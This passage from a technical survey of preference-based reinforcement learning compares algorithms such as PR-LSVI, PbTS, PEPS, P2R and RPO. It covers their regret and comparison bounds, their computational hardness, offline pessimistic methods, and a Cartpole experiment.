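The threshold ε appears in both bounds. A higher threshold requires fewer comparisons, but the learner tolerates errors of size ε in every round. Ignoring factors other than T, setting ε = T^(−β) for some β between 0 and ½ gives regret of order T^(1−β) with T^(2β) comparisons. For a million rounds, again ignoring other factors, the values are as follows.

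| β | Regret | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| ¼ | about 32,000 | 1,000 |
| ⅓ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| ½ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

No algorithm can improve on these exponents. Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 that every algorithm has regret of at least order √T in some environment, and that any algorithm guaranteeing regret of order T^(1−β) needs at least order T^(2β) comparisons in some environment. They proved this for contextual dueling bandits, where the learner sees a situation and picks two actions to compare. This is the special case of preference-based learning with one step per episode, so the lower bounds also apply to the general problem.

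A rough calculation explains the exponent. Regret of T^(1−β) over T rounds means an average loss of T^(−β) per round. To achieve it, the learner must be able to detect that one action is worse than another by about this amount. Detecting a difference of size ε from noisy binary comparisons takes about 1/ε² of them, which is T^(2β) when ε = T^(−β). The lower bound is for the worst case, so a learner may need far fewer comparisons when the good actions are much better than the others.

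The result is optimal only in T. Wu and Sun say that the dependence on d and H can probably be improved. Our own short calculation, which assumes that ε is small, confirms this for the number of comparisons. Every requested comparison has a squared bonus of at least πε²/(4σ_r²), and by the elliptical potential argument these squared bonuses sum to about 2d, up to logarithms. The number of comparisons is therefore at most of order dσ_r²/ε². Since σ_r is of order γ√d, this bound is of order d²γ²/ε², and its factor d²γ² is the square root of the published factor d⁴γ⁴.

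### How large the bound is

A polynomial regret bound can still be very large. The table evaluates the bound for d = H = 10, ignoring constants, logarithms and B. Including B would only make the numbers larger. The comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and ε is small enough that its term is negligible.

| | Total reward between 0 and 1 | Per-step rewards between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 5.09 | 22,028 |
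| γ | 2.26 | 148 |
| Term that grows with T | 710,000·√T | 47 million·√T |
| Term that does not grow with T | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Largest possible regret | 2T | 20T |
| Rounds until the bound is below this | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The theorem guarantees nothing until the number of rounds reaches the value in the last row, because before then even a learner that always earned zero would satisfy it. At one round per second, 6 × 10¹⁴ rounds take about 19 million years. The computation within each round is manageable, at least early on, since it consists of small regressions and one pass of value iteration.

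The term that does not grow with T accounts for most of this and comes from the truncation. The threshold α_U is 1/(d^(5/2)H^(3/2)γ), which is about 0.00004 in the middle column. For a feature vector of length 1, the norm falls below this only after about 500 million visits in the same direction. Until then, the algorithm assigns the maximum possible value to the future after this state-action pair. Over all rounds, the learner can visit insufficiently explored pairs up to about d⁶H⁴γ² times, and the proof allows an error of up to d^(5/2)H^(3/2)γ per visit. Multiplying the two gives the last term of the bound.

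These figures describe the theorem, and the algorithm may do much better with less noise and a higher threshold. A practitioner would tune both, though the proof would then no longer apply. The theorem is valuable mainly because it rules out an exponential dependence on the number of features or the size of the state space. An exponential dependence on H remains in κ, as the last column shows. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues later avoided truncation by leaving planning to an oracle.

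### Nonlinear models and the posterior

For rewards and transitions that are not linear in known features, Wu and Sun give a second algorithm, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS). It assumes that the true reward function and transition model are random draws from priors that the learner knows. In each round, the algorithm computes both posteriors, samples a reward function r_t and a transition model P_t from them, and runs the best policy for this pair. The comparator is again the policy from the previous round. The algorithm requests a comparison if two reward functions drawn from the posterior disagree by more than ε on average about the difference in reward between the two trajectories.

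The analysis does not need optimism. Because the model is drawn from the posterior, it has the same distribution as the true model given the data. The best value in the drawn model therefore equals, on average, the best value in the true model, so there is no loss from pessimistic draws to bound. The remaining error is in predicting the value of the chosen policy, and the proof splits it into an error about transitions and an error about reward differences.

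The regret, averaged over the prior, is of order

εT + H²·d_P·√(T log N_P) + κ·d_R·√(T log N_R),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_P and d_R are eluder dimensions, which limit how often new data can surprise the learner, and N_P and N_R measure the sizes of the classes. For the rewards, both refer to functions of two trajectories that give the difference in their total rewards, because comparisons reveal nothing else. The proof uses a version of the eluder dimension that adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones and is never larger than the usual version. With the usual version for the comparisons, the trade-off is again T^(1−β) against T^(2β). The smaller version also gives a bound on the comparisons, but it grows as T^(β+½).

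The planning step takes one call to an ordinary planner, so the computational difficulty moves to the posterior, which Wu and Sun identify as the bottleneck. The posterior probability of each reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to all the answers so far. A class with 2^H functions therefore has 2^H such products.

How hard it is to draw from the posterior depends on the class. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards are linear in known features and the prior is normal, then the log of the posterior density is concave, and polynomial-time methods can draw from it approximately. For other classes, drawing from the posterior can be NP-hard even if the environment is easy to learn. The following construction, which is derived here and does not appear in the paper, shows this.

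Suppose the evaluator has a hidden list w of H tastes, each + or −. In each episode the robot names a 3-SAT condition on three of them and earns 1 if w meets the condition and 0 otherwise. The prior treats all 2^H lists as equally likely. For any 3-SAT formula, suppose the data contain 3H comparisons for each of its conditions, each against a trajectory known to be worth 0 and all favouring the condition. Each such answer has probability 0.73 if w meets the condition and 0.5 if it does not. A list that violates at least one condition therefore has at most (0.5/0.73)^(3H) ≈ 0.32^H times the posterior probability of a list that satisfies them all. There are at most 2^H violating lists, so if the formula is satisfiable, a single draw from the posterior satisfies it with probability at least about 1 − 0.64^H, which is more than 99.9% for H = 20. An efficient method for drawing from every such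 posterior would therefore solve 3-SAT.

Yet this environment has only about 8H³ conditions. A learner can treat it as a tabular MDP, in which the state records the part of the condition named so far, and estimate a separate reward for each condition. This takes more comparisons because it ignores the connections between conditions, but the number is still polynomial in H. As with the oracle for the most informative pair, assuming access to posterior samples can add a hard step to an easy problem. The construction also relies on freely chosen data, which a real evaluator might never produce.

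In practice, researchers approximate the posterior, often by bootstrapping. They train several models on random resamples of the data and pick one in each round as if it were a draw from the posterior. Wu and Sun point out that earlier Thompson-sampling methods did this and performed competitively on common benchmarks. Their theorem assumes exact posteriors, so it does not cover the approximation.

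### Starting from existing comparisons

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) builds an informed prior from a fixed set of recorded comparisons before the learner takes any actions. Its algorithm, Top-two Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), aims for a good final policy rather than low regret.

The recorded trajectories show how the environment responds to actions, and the recorded answers show what the evaluator likes. Given the trajectories, the answers contain no further information about the transitions, so the learner can update its beliefs about transitions and rewards separately.

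In each online episode, PSPL draws two models, each consisting of transitions and a reward. It computes the best policy for each by dynamic programming or linear programming, runs both policies and updates the posteriors with the new comparison. When the posterior is wide, the two policies tend to differ, which makes the comparison informative. As the posterior narrows, the two draws increasingly agree. At the end, PSPL returns the best policy for the most probable model.

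DPS also compares the policies of two random models, but it is designed to perform well while it learns. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* explains why PSPL focuses on the final policy. Developers typically collect preferences in fixed batches and train a reward model on them, so they have a large recorded dataset but can collect only a few new interactions. Regret during this short online phase matters less than the quality of the policy learned by the end of it.

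PSPL has the same computational weakness as PbTS. With Bradley–Terry answers and a normal prior, the posterior over θ has no simple formula, because every answer multiplies it by another logistic function. Finding the most probable θ at the end is a convex problem, but the algorithm also needs two new posterior draws in every episode, which an implementation has to approximate. If it does this by fitting θ to randomly perturbed data, each draw becomes a logistic regression, which takes polynomial time but is not an exact draw from the posterior.

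## Reducing preference learning to ordinary reinforcement learning

A reduction uses an existing algorithm for numerical rewards, called the base algorithm, without changing it, whereas Wu and Sun built PR-LSVI by changing such an algorithm's noise, comparator and proof. In a reduction, the learner constructs a reward, passes it to the base algorithm as if it were the real one, and uses the policy that the algorithm returns. The whole method runs in polynomial time if the base algorithm does, constructing the reward is fast, and the number of runs is polynomial. Reductions differ mainly in what reward they construct and how often they run the base algorithm.

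### A contest in every state

Xu and colleagues published the first algorithms for preference-based learning with guarantees that hold after a finite number of comparisons. The simpler one, Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), assumes a simulator that can start in any state. Like value iteration, it works backwards from the last step, but it chooses actions through pairwise comparisons instead of Q-values. In each state, a dueling bandit algorithm (a method for finding the best of several options from noisy comparisons) selects two actions. The learner takes each action once from that state, follows the policy already found for the later steps, and receives a preference between the two continuations.

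For the conveyor under the Bradley–Terry model, the contests look like this.

| Step and state | Value of fast | Value of slow | Probability that fast wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, clear | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 2, clear | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| 2, jammed | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1, clear | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.52 |

The better action wins more often in every row, so choosing the winner of each contest gives the optimal policy without estimating any rewards. Some contests are close, and on a clear line at step 2 it takes about 1,200 comparisons for the majority to be right 95% of the time. But there is only one contest for each combination of state and step, regardless of how many policies there are.

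The guarantee assumes that, from any state, the evaluator prefers the better of two policies with a probability that exceeds ½ by at least a constant C₀ times the difference in value. In the table, the probability exceeds ½ by between 0.23 and 0.25 times the difference. A linear link always satisfies the assumption, but the Bradley–Terry model can violate it when rewards are so large that the answers are nearly noiseless.

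Without a simulator, the agent has to reach a state before it can compare two actions there. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) uses the reward-based algorithm EULER to reach the chosen state, with an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 everywhere else. Each time the agent arrives, it stops following EULER's policy, takes one of the two actions and continues with the policy already found, so each comparison requires two arrivals. If EULER rarely reaches a state, the agent may choose the wrong action there, but a mistake has little effect because other policies rarely reach that state either.

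Xu and colleagues count a state separately for each step at which it can occur, which gives S = 200 for the toy problem with ten states and twenty steps. They also assume that the total reward is at most 1. If each contest stops once it is accurate to about ε/H, PEPS needs, up to logarithmic factors,

H²SA/ε² comparisons and H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε steps.

If the contests use up the whole exploration budget instead, the figures are

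HS²A/ε² comparisons and H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε steps.

They describe this as a trade-off between comparisons and steps. In the toy problem with ε = 0.1, the two step counts are nearly equal, because they share a term of about 5 × 10¹⁴ and the terms that differ are only 1.3 × 10¹² and 6.4 × 10⁹. Stopping early is then clearly better, since it needs 32 million comparisons instead of 320 million. The 32 million is still H² = 400 times the known lower bound of SA/ε².

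In simulations, PEPS outperformed DPS and an older method, EPMC, on a 4 × 4 grid and on random MDPs with 20 states. Over 32 repetitions, its lead on the random MDPs exceeded two standard deviations. However, DPS and EPMC are designed for low regret, and the simulations measured only the final policy.

### Turning comparisons into reward labels

PEPS is limited to tabular MDPs because it needs a contest in every state. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) instead estimates the missing reward and passes the estimate to the base algorithm, which does the exploring. Its Preference-to-Reward Interface (P2R) first runs a random policy once and keeps the trajectory τ₀ as a fixed reference. It also maintains the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the base algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R proceeds as follows.

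1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. If all the remaining reward functions agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within 2ε₀, it returns the value given by any one of them.
3. Otherwise, the evaluator compares τ with τ₀ m times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the link function, returns that number, and removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

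Suppose the reference on the conveyor is three slow steps, worth 1.8. A lucky run of three fast steps beats it 77% of the time, and σ⁻¹(0.77) ≈ 1.21, close to the true difference of 1.2. Estimating this label to within 0.1 in 95% of cases requires m to be about 2,200. Every label is too low by the same amount, r(τ₀), so the shift is harmless.

The labels can be off by up to 2ε₀, so the base algorithm must tolerate errors of that size. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still returns an ε-optimal policy when every label is wrong by up to g(ε). Tabular algorithms meet this condition easily, because an error of ε/(4H) per step changes the value of any policy by at most ε/4. A policy within ε/2 of the best for the wrong rewards is therefore within ε of the best for the true ones. Many algorithms for linear models tolerate errors of ε divided by a polynomial in d and H.

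A general way to make other algorithms robust is to replace each reward with a random value, either 2H or −2H, whose average equals the reward. A small error in the reward then only slightly changes the probability of each outcome. If the algorithm uses C episodes, errors of up to 1/C change the probability of any sequence of outcomes by at most a factor of e, so the algorithm fails at most about three times as often.

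To count the comparisons, let d̄ be the eluder dimension of the reward class with a constant shift allowed, which is about d for d linear features. The third case can occur for at most d̄ trajectories, because each of them must be a surprise given the earlier labels. Each takes about κ²d̄/g(ε)² comparisons, for a total of

κ²d̄²/g(ε)².

This number does not grow with the number of episodes the base algorithm runs. The evaluators also work in at most d̄ batches, so training does not have to stop for an answer after every episode.

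The bound assumes that the m answers about the same pair are independent. A person who sees the same two trajectories 2,200 times will probably repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues express a similar doubt about an extension in which one evaluator ranks many copies of two trajectories at once. Different people could answer instead, but they may have different tastes.

The learner must also know the link function. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three outcomes, where the first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80% of the time, and the first beats the third 90.3% of the time. Under the logistic link, the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Under another increasing link, they are 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Suppose one action leads to the first outcome with probability 0.61 and to the third with probability 0.39, while another always leads to the second. (The published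 example mistakenly swaps the two probabilities.) The first action has an expected reward of −0.02 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the other, while the second action's reward is 0 under both. The better action therefore depends on the link, even when the winning probabilities are known exactly.

### Which base algorithms are fast

The interface takes little computation when rewards are linear, because the remaining parameter vectors form a convex set and finding the largest disagreement about one trajectory means maximising a linear function over pairs from that set. For general reward classes, this requires the same difficult search as computing PbOP's preference bonus. The rest of the running time depends on the base algorithm.

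Wang and colleagues state that the method is computationally efficient for one utility-based case, tabular MDPs with the base algorithm UCBVI-BF. It needs about H³SA/ε² episodes, the same as with numerical rewards, and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons. But UCBVI-BF needs a reward at every step, so the evaluators must compare single state-action pairs by their immediate reward, and one reason for comparing whole trajectories was to avoid such judgements. On the conveyor, they would have to say whether working fast on a clear line is better than working slowly on a jammed one. An advantage is that immediate rewards differ by at most 1, so κ only needs to be 5.09.

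With comparisons of whole trajectories, the base algorithm must learn from one number per episode. Wang and colleagues use optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), which keeps a set of plausible models and searches for the policy and model with the highest predicted value. With d linear reward features, this takes about κ²d³/ε² comparisons. They also adapt OMLE to use comparisons directly, which reduces the dependence on the reward features to about κ²d² but adds a term for learning the transitions. Both methods search a version space. For larger environments, Wang and colleagues combine state-action comparisons with GOLF, an algorithm that searches a set of Q-functions. They do not claim that any of these algorithms runs in polynomial time.

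A different base algorithm could fill this gap for tabular MDPs. Efroni and colleagues' sampling algorithm learns from one total reward per episode and needs only ordinary planning. Combined with the interface and the coin-toss trick, it should give a method for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories that runs in polynomial time for a given κ. However, the number of comparisons would grow as 1/ε⁴, because the base algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes and the trick therefore tolerates errors of only about ε². This combination does not appear in either paper.

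### Preferences with no reward behind them

A reward makes preferences transitive. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, the Bradley–Terry model implies that most prefer A to C. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which people's preferences were not transitive. They also study preferences that no reward can explain.

Suppose a cleaning robot can leave a kitchen in state A, B or C. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time, so each state loses to another. A robot that chooses A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3 wins exactly half the time against each state. A randomised policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy is called a von Neumann winner, and one always exists. PbOP's assumption that such a policy exists therefore always holds if policies can randomise like this.

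Finding a von Neumann winner amounts to solving a game in which two players each act in their own copy of the environment, and a player's payoff is the probability that the evaluator prefers their trajectory. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another policy, and the equilibrium policies are von Neumann winners. Xu and colleagues had not pursued this goal because finding one usually involves an exponential number of policies.

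Wang and colleagues avoid the long list when preferences depend only on the final state, as with the kitchen. They run two learners against each other. In each episode, both clean a kitchen and the evaluator picks the better result. The winner receives a reward of 1 at the end, and the loser receives 0. The reward for leaving the kitchen in state A keeps changing because the opponent keeps changing its policy. Each learner therefore uses an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, which guarantees low regret even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. Low regret means that no fixed policy would have done much better. If both learners have low regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium. The method outputs a policy chosen at random from one learner's past policies.

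Polynomial-time algorithms for adversarial MDPs exist in two standard settings. For tabular MDPs, the method needs about S²AH³/ε² comparisons. For linear MDPs, Wang and colleagues obtain a bound of d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, in which the 1/ε⁷ factor alone is ten million at ε = 0.1.

Restricting preferences to final states keeps planning easy. Once we fix the opponent's policy, each final state has a probability of winning, which we can use as an ordinary additive reward at the last step. The method also covers preferences that depend on a short summary of the trajectory, such as whether the conveyor ever jammed, if we add the summary to the state.

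For preferences over whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues use another version of OMLE and again make no claim about its running time. The example of the parcel customer with the 3-SAT conditions shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can handle all such preferences unless NP = RP. If the formula is satisfiable, any policy that no opponent beats more than 55% of the time must satisfy the formula in more than three quarters of its runs, so finding an approximate equilibrium would solve 3-SAT.

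### A new reward in every round

The interface runs its base algorithm once and supplies it with many labels. In the algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), the learner runs the base algorithm again in every round, each time on a complete reward vector. This vector is again a random θ̃ drawn around the estimate θ̂, and the comparator is again the previous round's policy. The planning oracle only has to be accurate to 1/√T, so its errors add at most order √T to the regret. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the total regret is at most

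√(κd³T).

The proof relies on the same fixed chance of optimism as in the previous section. It works in any MDP for which the planning oracle exists. The dependence on the number of features, d, is d^(3/2), compared with d³ for PR-LSVI.

Wu and Sun present PR-LSVI as model-free, since it fits value functions and never estimates transition probabilities. Only PbTS, their algorithm for nonlinear models, is model-based, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' description of Wu and Sun's approach as model-based is inaccurate. PR-LSVI also skips a comparison when random rewards tend to agree about it, and the interface in Wang and colleagues' reduction skips one when the remaining reward functions agree. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues are therefore also inaccurate when they write that neither work addresses the need to reduce feedback or select queries.

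A variant of RPO aims for a good final policy. It draws θ̃ around zero rather than around θ̂, so the learner explores without favouring policies that look good. At the end, it averages the estimates θ̂ from all rounds and plans once for the average. With high probability, the resulting policy is ε-optimal after about κd³/ε² rounds. REGIME needs κ²d²/ε² comparisons but has to find the best pair of policies. The answers don't affect which policies this variant runs, so evaluators could label all the pairs at the end, as with REGIME.

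The separate variant provides a high-probability guarantee for one particular policy, but its regret during learning can be linear. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can achieve both low regret and such a guarantee. The low-regret variant comes close, because a random choice among its past policies has an expected shortfall of the same order, √(κd³/T).

### Selecting from trajectories already collected

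RPO needs a human answer in every round, even for pairs that would provide little information. An extension, LRPO-OD (lazy RPO with optimal design), collects trajectories in batches, then selects the comparisons.

Within a batch, the learner keeps θ̂ and the comparison policy fixed. In every round it draws a new θ̃, runs the resulting policy and stores the pair of trajectories without requesting a label. It also tracks what the determinant of the design matrix would be if it had requested labels for every stored pair. The batch ends when this determinant exceeds 1 + C times its value at the start of the batch. The learner then selects stored pairs one at a time, always taking the pair that raises the actual determinant most. It stops when it has matched the determinant for the whole batch or selected as many pairs as the batch contains. People can label the selected pairs in parallel.

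The selection uses the same greedy rule as REGIME, but the search is easy because the candidates are in a list. Checking one pair takes about d² operations, and the whole selection takes about 1.5 million for a batch of 31 pairs with 40 features. Finding the best subset is still a hard combinatorial problem, but the log-determinant has diminishing returns, meaning that each new pair adds less when the learner has already selected others. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. The learner can select only among trajectories that its random policies produced, so exploration still depends on the random rewards.

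The regret grows only by constant factors, to order √((1 + C)κd³T). The number of batches is at most

(d / log(1 + C)) · log(1 + TM²/(λd)),

where M bounds the length of a trajectory's feature vector. With d = 40, C = 1, λ = M² and 10,000 rounds, this is about 320 batches with an average of 31 rounds each. In the worst case, the number of comparisons is still of order T, as the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues requires, so any saving has to come from favourable problems.

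### The Cartpole experiment

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on Cartpole, a standard control task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They simulated the evaluator with the task's built-in reward and used PPO as the planning oracle. Each run had 30 rounds of 30 PPO steps each. In every round, the learner sampled five trajectories from each of the two policies, so a run could use at most 150 comparisons. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds and measured the true reward of the current policy and the number of comparisons.

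RPO, its lazy version without optimal design, and LRPO-OD all performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD reached the highest reward and used far fewer comparisons than the others. The pure-exploration variants also ended with good policies but earned poor rewards during training, as the theory predicts.

The PPO baseline read the true reward 4,915,200 times, while RPO needed at most 150 binary answers. RPO greatly reduced the feedback needed, but not the simulation. If each PPO step in RPO processed as much experience as in the baseline (24 steps in each of 4,096 parallel environments), one run of RPO used about 88 million simulated steps. The simulation was fast, and 30 rounds took less than three minutes on one desktop machine.

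The experiment shows that the method can be implemented, but it does not test the theorem, because PPO lacks the oracle's guarantee and the experimenters chose the noise size with a simple formula instead of the one in the proof. They did not compare RPO with PR-LSVI or the interface, and they acknowledge that simple control tasks with synthetic feedback are a limited test.

### What "tractable given an oracle" means

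The table compares the guarantees, omitting logarithmic factors. Their scales differ because PEPS counts states separately for each step and each paper normalises rewards in its own way.

| Method | Environment | What evaluators compare | Guarantee | Runs of the base algorithm or planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEPS | tabular | trajectories from the same state | H²SA/ε² comparisons | one per state |
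| Interface with UCBVI-BF | tabular | single state-action pairs | κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons | one |
| Interface with OMLE | model classes with a small eluder-type dimension | trajectories | κ²d³/ε² comparisons | one, with no known polynomial-time method |
| Two adversarial learners | tabular | final states, with no reward assumed | S²AH³/ε² comparisons | two |
| PR-LSVI | linear MDP | trajectories | regret d³H^(5/2)γ√T plus a constant | T passes of value iteration |
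| RPO, low regret | any with a planning oracle | trajectories | regret √(κd³T) | T |
| RPO, final policy | any with a planning oracle | trajectories | κd³/ε² comparisons | T + 1 |
| LRPO-OD | any with a planning oracle | trajectories | regret √((1 + C)κd³T) | T, plus one per batch |

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call RPO tractable in general MDPs. Their guarantee assumes a planning oracle, which is reasonable in one respect, since any efficient preference learner can serve as a planner. An efficient oracle provably exists for tabular and linear MDPs. Unless NP = RP, none exists for the environments that Kane and colleagues constructed, where only the optimal value functions are linear, so the guarantee does not apply there. For neural-network policies, PPO replaces the oracle, and it is unknown whether the guarantee applies.

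If the transitions are unknown, the oracle also has to run episodes to learn them, and RPO's regret does not include these episodes. In the toy problem, the benchmark of SAH³/ε² gives 3.2 billion episodes for a single call with accuracy 0.01, the accuracy RPO requests when T = 10,000. Ten thousand separate calls would take 32 trillion episodes, but the regret bound covers only the 20,000 that supply trajectories for comparison. PR-LSVI's bound covers every episode the learner runs, so comparing d^(3/2) with d³ is unfair to PR-LSVI. The uncounted episodes matter less if the learner has a fast simulator and only human answers are scarce.

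Reward-free exploration, as in the first stage of REGIME, would remove most of this overhead, because the learner could answer every later call by planning in the same model. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that this is efficient in theory, but that practical systems use policy optimisation methods such as PPO, which start a new search for each reward.

The number of calls would still be T. Lazy batches reduce how often people have to respond, but LRPO-OD plans for a new random reward in every round. For κ = 5.09 and 40 features, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 33 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With known transitions, value iteration on the toy problem could handle that many calls in minutes. At the speed of the Cartpole runs, about six seconds per round, PPO would need almost six years. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether fewer calls would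 be enough.

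## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

An offline learner must choose a policy from recorded trajectories and preferences, without running any policies itself. It doesn't have to search for an informative pair to compare, so it avoids the step that makes optimism NP-hard. But a policy can look good only because the data contain little about it. The usual remedy is pessimism, choosing the policy whose worst plausible value is highest. With linear rewards and known transitions, this is a convex problem solvable in polynomial time.

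### Why the best estimate is not enough

Suppose a delivery robot has an old route and a hundred rarely tried alternatives, each with a reward 1 lower than the old route's. The records contain three comparisons of each alternative with the old route. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an alternative wins all three with probability 0.019, so there is an 86% chance that at least one of the hundred wins all three. A learner that picks the route with the highest estimated reward will therefore probably choose a worse route.

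Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that more data need not solve this. For any number of comparisons n above one, they construct a four-action problem in which the policy that is best under the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average. A pessimistic learner's loss on the same problem shrinks as 1/√n. Both learners use the same estimate of θ and differ only in how they choose a policy from it.

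### The same norm with a minus sign

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the learner measures every policy against a reference with feature vector v, such as the average features of the recorded trajectories. The pessimistic lead of a policy π over the reference is its smallest lead for any θ in the confidence ellipsoid:

min ⟨θ, φ(π) − v⟩ = ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − v⟩ − β‖φ(π) − v‖,

with the last norm taken in V⁻¹. An optimistic learner takes the maximum over the ellipsoid instead, which gives the same formula with a plus sign.

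Zhu and colleagues state the pessimistic formula without discussing running time, but a time bound follows from its structure. For a fixed θ, the lead is linear in the occupancy measure of π. The minimum over θ is therefore concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. Because the occupancy measures satisfy a short list of linear constraints, standard convex solvers can find the one that maximizes this minimum in time polynomial in S, A and H. The resulting policy takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the occupancy.

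A planning oracle is also enough, which helps when there are too many states to list. The learner searches the ellipsoid for the θ that minimizes the best policy's lead. This is a convex problem in d unknowns, and each step needs one planning call. A random mixture of the policies found during the search is close to the best pessimistic policy.

For example, suppose the robot has only two alternatives to the old route, A and B. The evaluator preferred A to the old route in 62 of 99 comparisons and B in 2 of 3. If A and B each have their own feature and the old route's features are all zero, the estimated rewards are about 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. With λ = 1, the design matrix has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. The table uses β = 1 and includes policies that choose between A and B at random.

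| Probability of route B | Estimated lead | Uncertainty | Pessimistic lead | Optimistic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

An optimistic learner and one that trusts the estimates both take route B. A pessimistic learner would choose A if it had to pick one route, but it does best by taking B 12% of the time, because the errors in the two estimates partly average out. An optimistic learner never needs to randomise, because its objective is convex in the route probabilities and so has a maximum where one route is always taken. Both calculations are trivial with two routes, but only the pessimistic one remains easy in the toy problem with 10¹²⁰ policies.

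If the ellipsoid contains the true θ*, the true lead of any policy is at least its pessimistic lead and exceeds it by at most twice its uncertainty term. The learner's policy has the highest pessimistic lead, so it falls short of the best policy π* by at most

2β‖φ(π*) − v‖.

The bound depends only on the uncertainty about π*, so the data need not cover any bad policies. In the example, the bound is 0.2 if A is the best route and 1.0 if B is. For a learner that simply picks the policy with the highest estimated value, the bound also includes the uncertainty about the policy it picks, which may be very large.

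Zhu and colleagues call the norm in this bound, computed with the average design matrix V/n, a concentrability coefficient. If its value is C, about κ²dC²/ε² comparisons are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. At least order dC²/ε² comparisons are necessary in the worst case, so the method is optimal for a fixed κ.

The coefficient also depends on the choice of v. In their example, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparisons test only the second coordinate. With v = 0, the coefficient grows without limit as λ goes to zero, but with v = (1, 0), it is at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

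### Where the convex argument stops

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) applies pessimism to general reward functions, including trajectory-level ones. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best. It then searches all history-dependent policies for the one that most outperforms a reference distribution of trajectories under the least favorable of these reward functions. The paper describes this max–min problem over a version space as "computationally hard in general". For practical use, it suggests replacing the likelihood constraint with a penalty on reward functions that fit the data badly.

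The difficulty of the search depends on the form of the rewards. If they are additive and the transitions are known, the worst-case lead is concave in the occupancy measure for any version space, because it is a minimum of linear functions. If the rewards are also linear in features and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the version space is convex too, so FREEHAND's max–min problem can be solved in polynomial time. When neural networks represent the rewards, even finding the worst reward for one given policy is a nonconvex problem with no known efficient method.

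Trajectory-level rewards cause a different difficulty, which pessimism cannot remove. Even when the data identify the reward exactly, so that the version space contains one function, the max–min still requires planning for that reward, which is NP-hard for the parcel customer whose conditions encode a 3-SAT formula.

When the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND also takes the minimum over plausible transition models. A policy's occupancy measure changes with the model, so there is no longer one fixed set of occupancy measures on which the objective is concave. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes an earlier method because its explicit penalties are intractable to compute for general function classes. That method subtracts the largest disagreement between any two plausible rewards about a trajectory, and between any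 two plausible transition models about a state-action pair.

The problem is easier in tabular environments. With numerical rewards, pessimistic algorithms for tabular and linear settings are efficient in both data and computation, according to *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023). A tabular algorithm that learns from comparisons could use the same approach by fitting a single transition model and subtracting a penalty for each state-action pair that appears rarely in the data. The total penalty is linear in the occupancy measure under the fitted model, so the objective stays concave.

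Zhan and colleagues also give a version without max–min, which uses comparisons of two actions in the same state, as the third version of REGIME does. The learner estimates how much worse each action is than the best one and takes the action with the smallest estimated gap. This version needs no transition model or planner, but the data must cover the states that the best policy visits and every action in those states, and near-ties between the best action and others must be rare.

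### Covering steps or whole trajectories

The number of comparisons FREEHAND needs is about C²κ²/ε² times the logarithm of the size of the reward class, where C compares a reward function's error on the target policy with its typical error on the recorded pairs. C is zero when the target is the reference itself, so the learned policy is never worse than the reference as long as the version space contains the true reward. The reference has a lead of zero over itself under every reward, and the learner picks a policy whose worst-case lead is at least zero.

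For unrestricted reward functions, C² can be as large as the trajectory coverage, which is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. For example, the packing robot's data might be collected by choosing between two actions with a fair coin toss at each of 20 steps. A deterministic target policy makes any single action at most twice as likely as it was in the data, but the ratio for its whole trajectory is 2²⁰, or about a million.

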